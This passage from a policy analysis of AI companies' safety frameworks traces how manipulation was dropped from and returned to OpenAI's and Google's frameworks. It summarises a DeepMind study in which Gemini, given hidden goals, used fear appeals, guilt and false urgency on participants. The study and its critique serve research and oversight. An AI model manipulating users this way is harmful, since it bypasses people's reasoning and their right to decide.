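The frameworks themselves bind companies less firmly than their reputation suggests. SaferAI found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" about important steps like pausing development, and that readers often can't tell who makes the final decision. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail, and the median score on that criterion was zero. xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the accompanying safety documentation, even though it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

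The third premise therefore fails, though by more at some companies than at others. OpenAI delayed Astra under its framework, and none of its other policies is known to let a bias test delay a release. The gap between the framework and other policies is narrower at Anthropic, because the company has loosened its promises about catastrophic risks. Campaigners who get discrimination added to a weak framework might gain a threshold and a public report, but still no power to stop a release.

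### Managing harms after release

Developers can also reply that many societal harms can be managed only after release. Testing a model cannot show how many employers will use it to screen applicants or whether they will follow its advice. If they are right, a pre-release threshold is the wrong tool for these harms, and developers are not at fault for omitting one.

The Partnership on AI agrees with much of this. Pratt and Tanjaya argue that evaluations and benchmarks do not directly show whether a system is safe once people use it in a complex society. They give the example of non-consensual intimate imagery, where data on how many requests produce such images would help officials judge how likely this misuse is and write proportionate rules. The data could also reveal benefits, which a list of risks leaves out.

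They recommend four practices, after six working-group sessions, a workshop and a review of what companies already do. Developers should share information about how people use their models and support research on measurable signs of social change, such as effects on jobs and energy use. They should also report incidents and violations of their policies, and publish summaries of users' feedback and how they responded to it.

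Current practice falls well short of this. Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers collect some of the information but generally do not share it, even in aggregate. Civil-society groups, academics and journalists lead much of the research on labour and the environment. Most developers offer a feedback form or an email address, but few disclose what happens to complaints. These findings come from public documents, so some companies may be doing more in private.

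Some obstacles are not the companies' fault. No agreed standard says who should record what, so each organisation can say the job belongs to another. Users have a right to privacy, and contracts may prevent an application developer from passing data back. The developer of an open model may never learn who has downloaded it or why. Other obstacles have more to do with self-interest, since a company that publishes evidence of harm may invite lawsuits or lose customers. Pratt and Tanjaya think governments should consider mandatory rules where companies' incentives conflict with the public interest, a notable position for a body with so many company members.

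The reply about timing holds for job losses and much discrimination, but not for every harm. Data workers do their work and data centres use electricity before a model's release, so a developer could report on both at launch. Reuel and colleagues chose their seven subjects partly because developers can often assess them without knowing how customers will use a model. For example, a developer can check for stereotypes in advance and look for their effects later. With an open model, a check before release may also be the developer's last chance to fix problems.

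Monitoring also has to lead to action. In frontier safety frameworks, companies at least try to specify in advance what they will do if a test goes badly. Pratt and Tanjaya ask developers to document effects and share them, but do not propose a level of harm at which a developer must change or withdraw a model. They admit that it may be impossible to attribute a social change to one model, which would make any such level hard to set.

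The recruitment tool shows how difficult this could be. Its developer may see that thousands of employers are asking the model to rank applicants, but not who gets the jobs. Each employer knows whom it hired, but may have too few applicants to notice a pattern, and a rejected applicant sees only one decision. Someone would have to combine these records to show that the model was at fault. Pratt and Tanjaya recommend that governments build national bodies to monitor models after release, and such a body could combine the records if it had the power to demand them. A developer could help by agreeing in advance to supply its own.

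## Manipulation: a societal harm that was removed and came back

OpenAI applies the argument for managing harms after release to the use of AI to manipulate people. The company tracked this harm in its first safety framework, dropped it, and later listed it in a different document. Google DeepMind, meanwhile, added it to an existing framework. The Partnership on AI's figure of risks includes disinformation, a closely related harm. Manipulation is therefore a good case for testing why frameworks leave out societal harms and what might lead them to include one.

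### Persuasion, disinformation and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what people believe or do, including by honest argument. Disinformation is content that someone spreads knowing it is false. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. The paper treats manipulation as harmful even when it fails, because it does not respect the person's right to decide.

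A company might use a chatbot to sell a risky investment fund. If the chatbot describes the fund accurately and a customer buys it, that is ordinary persuasion. If the company has the chatbot quote invented profits, the company is spreading disinformation and also manipulating the customer. If everything the chatbot says about the fund is true, but it keeps telling a widower that his children will be ashamed of him unless he invests, it is manipulating him without disinformation.

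These differences affect what a developer can test. Researchers can study one-to-one manipulation by letting people talk to a model. Disinformation does most of its damage after someone posts a model's text elsewhere, so the developer would also need to know who saw the text and whether they believed it.

### How manipulation left the frameworks and returned

OpenAI (2023) made persuasion one of four tracked categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published that December. The framework graded models by the level of human persuasion they could match at almost no cost. A Low model could match a poor article, and a Medium model could match an opinion piece from a reputable newspaper. A High model would be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and a Critical one could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI said it would not release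 a model that still scored High after safeguards, or continue developing one that still scored Critical.

These levels were vague. It is hard to imagine a test for a country-wide change agent, and OpenAI called its thresholds speculative. Still, the company had written a threshold that could block a release over a largely societal harm. It justified the High level by the possible effect on elections, without mentioning deaths or financial losses.

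In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It wrote that persuasion risks did not fit the updated framework's five criteria for inclusion, but did not say which ones they failed. It also thought many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It said it would rely on its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for standards and state laws on showing where AI-generated media comes from.

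Information about a video's origin may help a viewer spot a fake, but it would do little for the widower, who already knows he is talking to a chatbot. OpenAI also gave persuasion a lower status than nuclear weapons, which it moved to a research tier with a promise to develop better tests. It put persuasion in neither tier, but said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are.

OpenAI did not argue that persuasion had become less dangerous since 2023, so its removal seems to support the view that strict criteria keep societal harms out of frameworks. But OpenAI published the criteria and dropped persuasion in the same revision, so outsiders can't tell whether the criteria led to the decision or OpenAI chose them partly to justify it.

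Five months later, Google DeepMind added the risk that OpenAI had removed. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, reasonably resulting in severe additional harm. Google kept the threshold in its April 2026 revision and recommended stronger protection against theft for models that reach it. Google would also need a safety case and internal approval before releasing such a model. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

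OpenAI listed harmful manipulation again in May 2026, in the Frontier Governance Framework that explains how it meets its legal obligations. The framework sets out three tiers of capability, with examples, for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Manipulation gets one short paragraph, where OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and refers to "this risk tier" without defining one. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk, and that monitoring after release may address it better than testing models beforehand.

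OpenAI had four levels for persuasion in 2023 and none in 2026, which is odd. The old levels needed work, but OpenAI does not explain why it dropped them instead of improving them. The Preparedness Framework still omits persuasion. OpenAI does promise in the newer document not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, but without a tier, its staff have no stated level of manipulation to compare a model with.

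### Can a developer measure manipulation before release?

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation in nine experiments with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's most advanced models at the time, on questions about public policy, personal finance and health.

Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the question with the model for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in all of these conversations. In half of them, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the rest, they gave it no tactics and told it not to deceive people or make things up.

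Participants then gave their opinion again and made two choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum in local currency) between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to consult a financial adviser about the plan and whether to stake a small bonus on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the health experiments, they could consult an adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the funds, groups and supplements.

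The table compares the conversations with the cards:

| Outcome | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant held the original view more strongly | More often with both versions of the model, especially the one told to manipulate | More often with both versions | Less often with the version given only a goal |
| Participant switched sides | More often with both versions | More often with both versions | More often only with the version told to manipulate |
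| Participant signed the petition or asked for advice | No clear difference | More often with both versions | No clear difference |
| Participant committed money | More often with both versions | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, they were less likely to become firmer in their views but more likely to sign up or pay. A company that tested its model only on Americans could badly misjudge the risk elsewhere.

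The researchers also used a language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 per cent of the tested model's responses when they told it to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when they gave it only a goal. Yet the two versions were about equally effective on policy. Appeals to fear or guilt tended to accompany smaller changes in people's views, while attacks on other groups tended to accompany larger ones. These correlations are tentative because the researchers did not correct for the number of relationships they tested.

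The experiments are good evidence that a developer can measure, before release, how a chatbot influences the person using it. They are weaker evidence about manipulation, because Akbulut and colleagues counted any change of mind as a success, even one that followed a sound argument. The version given only a goal used far fewer manipulative tactics and usually did as well, so much of the effect may have been ordinary persuasion. People may also learn more from a conversation than from cards, which the researchers suggest as one explanation for the finance results. A neutral chatbot would have been a more informative comparison than the cards.

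A small bonus is also far from the severe harm in Google's threshold. Ethical rules stop researchers from ruining anyone's finances to see whether a model could do it, so any test of this kind has to stop well short of that harm. Akbulut and colleagues do not say how large an effect would put a model over the threshold. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in a controlled setting may not predict behaviour outside it.

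The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the use of a model to write material for influence campaigns, which is OpenAI's example of a risk that companies can best address after release. Google measured how a chatbot affects its own user, while OpenAI was concerned with what someone might do with the chatbot's output. Both companies could be right about the harm they had in mind. OpenAI can look for a group of accounts that produces thousands of political posts, and no laboratory test would reveal who planned to do that. But this is a poor reason not to test for the manipulation of users, since Google has shown one way to do it and published its materials.

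A developer could test a model before release and also gather information about its real-world use. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the European Commission's AI Office discussed how such information could complement tests before release.

### What brought it back

The law is the best explanation for why OpenAI began covering manipulation again. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI lists the same four in its legal framework, which it says it designed partly to meet the code. It did not restore persuasion to its Preparedness Framework, where it chooses the risks itself. Microsoft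 and xAI also added manipulation after the EU finalised the code.

Companies seem to have responded less to the prospect of a rule than to the rule itself. In March 2025, the human rights group WITNESS (2025) commented on a draft of the code that already named harmful manipulation, but OpenAI dropped persuasion the following month. Anthropic still has no threshold for manipulation in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond the policy. The law can evidently add a risk to a company's compliance documents without changing which risks the company chooses to track voluntarily.

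Google's motives are harder to work out. Flynn and colleagues say the new threshold builds on DeepMind's own research into how AI manipulates people, and they do not mention EU law. A Google DeepMind representative said in September 2025 that the company had developed new tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*. Better measurement therefore probably contributed to the decision. But the EU had finalised its code only two months earlier, and Google's new category had the same name as the one in the code. Google may have been using its research to prepare for the law. Its public documents do not show whether it would have added the threshold without the code.

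Having a way to measure manipulation was not enough to bring it back at OpenAI. King announced the release of Google's study and testing materials in March 2026, and two months later OpenAI published its legal framework without any tiers for manipulation. OpenAI may have needed more time, or thought the method unsuited to influence operations. If persuasion originally failed to meet OpenAI's criteria for severity or speed, better measurement would not have changed the decision.

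There is little direct evidence that campaigners brought manipulation back. Some wanted the EU to go further. WITNESS worried that if companies could choose which other risks to assess, they might overlook harms to fundamental rights. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, notes that the final code tells developers to consider risks to rights and society but singles out four risks for particular attention. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD, 2025) complained that the code mentions threats to democracy only under harmful manipulation, and in abstract language. It wanted the code to name concrete dangers to elections, such as voter suppression.

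These comments came after the drafters had included manipulation, so they are not evidence of who persuaded the drafters to include it. Civil-society groups may have influenced an earlier draft. If so, they changed the companies' documents through the EU, which would also explain why the companies do not credit them.

### Developers with broader lists

The Canadian developer Cohere (2025) departs much further from the usual list. In its framework, Cohere assesses the likelihood and severity of four example harms: discriminatory results, insecure code, child sexual abuse material and malware. Its discrimination example involves a human-resources manager who uses a model to summarise job applications. Cohere rates this harm as highly likely and highly severe, because one person could lose a job and many cases could harm a whole group. It rates child sexual abuse material as unlikely in a business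 setting but very severe.

Cohere also has a release rule that covers these harms. It considers a model acceptable if tests show no significant decline from the previous version, and it says it will investigate and fix any decline before deployment. The tests include a public benchmark for biased text, so a bad result on bias could delay a release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks do not provide for such a delay.

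This rule avoids the difficult question of how much bias is too much, but if the previous model was unfair, the next one can be equally unfair and still pass. Several small declines, none significant alone, could also add up. Cohere cannot see how customers use models on their own computers, so it leaves much of the monitoring to them.

Cohere's list covers more societal harms but fewer catastrophic ones. The company says it focuses on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", and criticises research on biological risk for looking mainly at access to information and neglecting the other steps in making a weapon. Waiting until a danger can be observed may leave a developer little time to prepare. Cohere's position was easier to defend in February 2025, before Astra reached OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold.

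Cohere's example also shows how much a framework's rating depends on what the rater expects of a framework. SaferAI ranked Cohere last of the twelve companies it graded, and gave no credit for including discrimination when it scored coverage.

Cohere's customers are the more likely reason for its choice. Cohere sells mainly to businesses and notes that they may have legal duties not to discriminate, so a biased model could lose it sales. Commercial interest can evidently add risks to a company's list as well as remove them. Being small or based outside the United States does not explain the choice, because METR's list also includes Naver of South Korea, G42 and Magic, and METR did not record discrimination for any of them. It did for NVIDIA, which is large and based in the United States.

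Anthropic's less obvious exception is its threshold for automated research, which covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI itself. Anthropic justifies the threshold partly by the risk to the global balance of power. A country or company could use such research to gain overwhelming power without injuring anyone.

For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research, which it finds easier to assess than the balance of power. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also cross the threshold if automated research had plausibly doubled the speed of AI progress, or Anthropic expected it to, and progress seemed likely to accelerate further.

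Anthropic's test of whether a model could replace its researchers is a threshold for job displacement, and it gives unions a clear precedent, although it covers only one company's researchers and Anthropic uses it to predict a different harm. Google has a similar threshold for automating the work of its own AI research teams at roughly the same cost. Both companies have therefore described the point at which a model can do people's jobs. Extending these thresholds to accountants or call-centre staff would take a lot of research on what those jobs involve, but it would not require a new kind of threshold.

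Few of these documents credit civil society for the choice of risks. Flynn and colleagues mention collaboration with experts in industry, academia and government. For the manipulation study, Akbulut and colleagues consulted independent psychologists, sociologists, political scientists and economists, a wider range of advice than most frameworks describe. They consulted these experts about which tactics to measure, not about whether to track manipulation. Anthropic says that unnamed readers prompted it to clarify its threshold for automated research in April 2026, but that the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance.

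Cohere is the clearest exception. It thanks researchers at CDT and the Ada Lovelace Institute for reviewing its framework. Both organizations signed the civil-society communiqué after the 2023 summit. Cohere does not say what the reviewers recommended, so discrimination may already have been on the framework's risk list when they read it.
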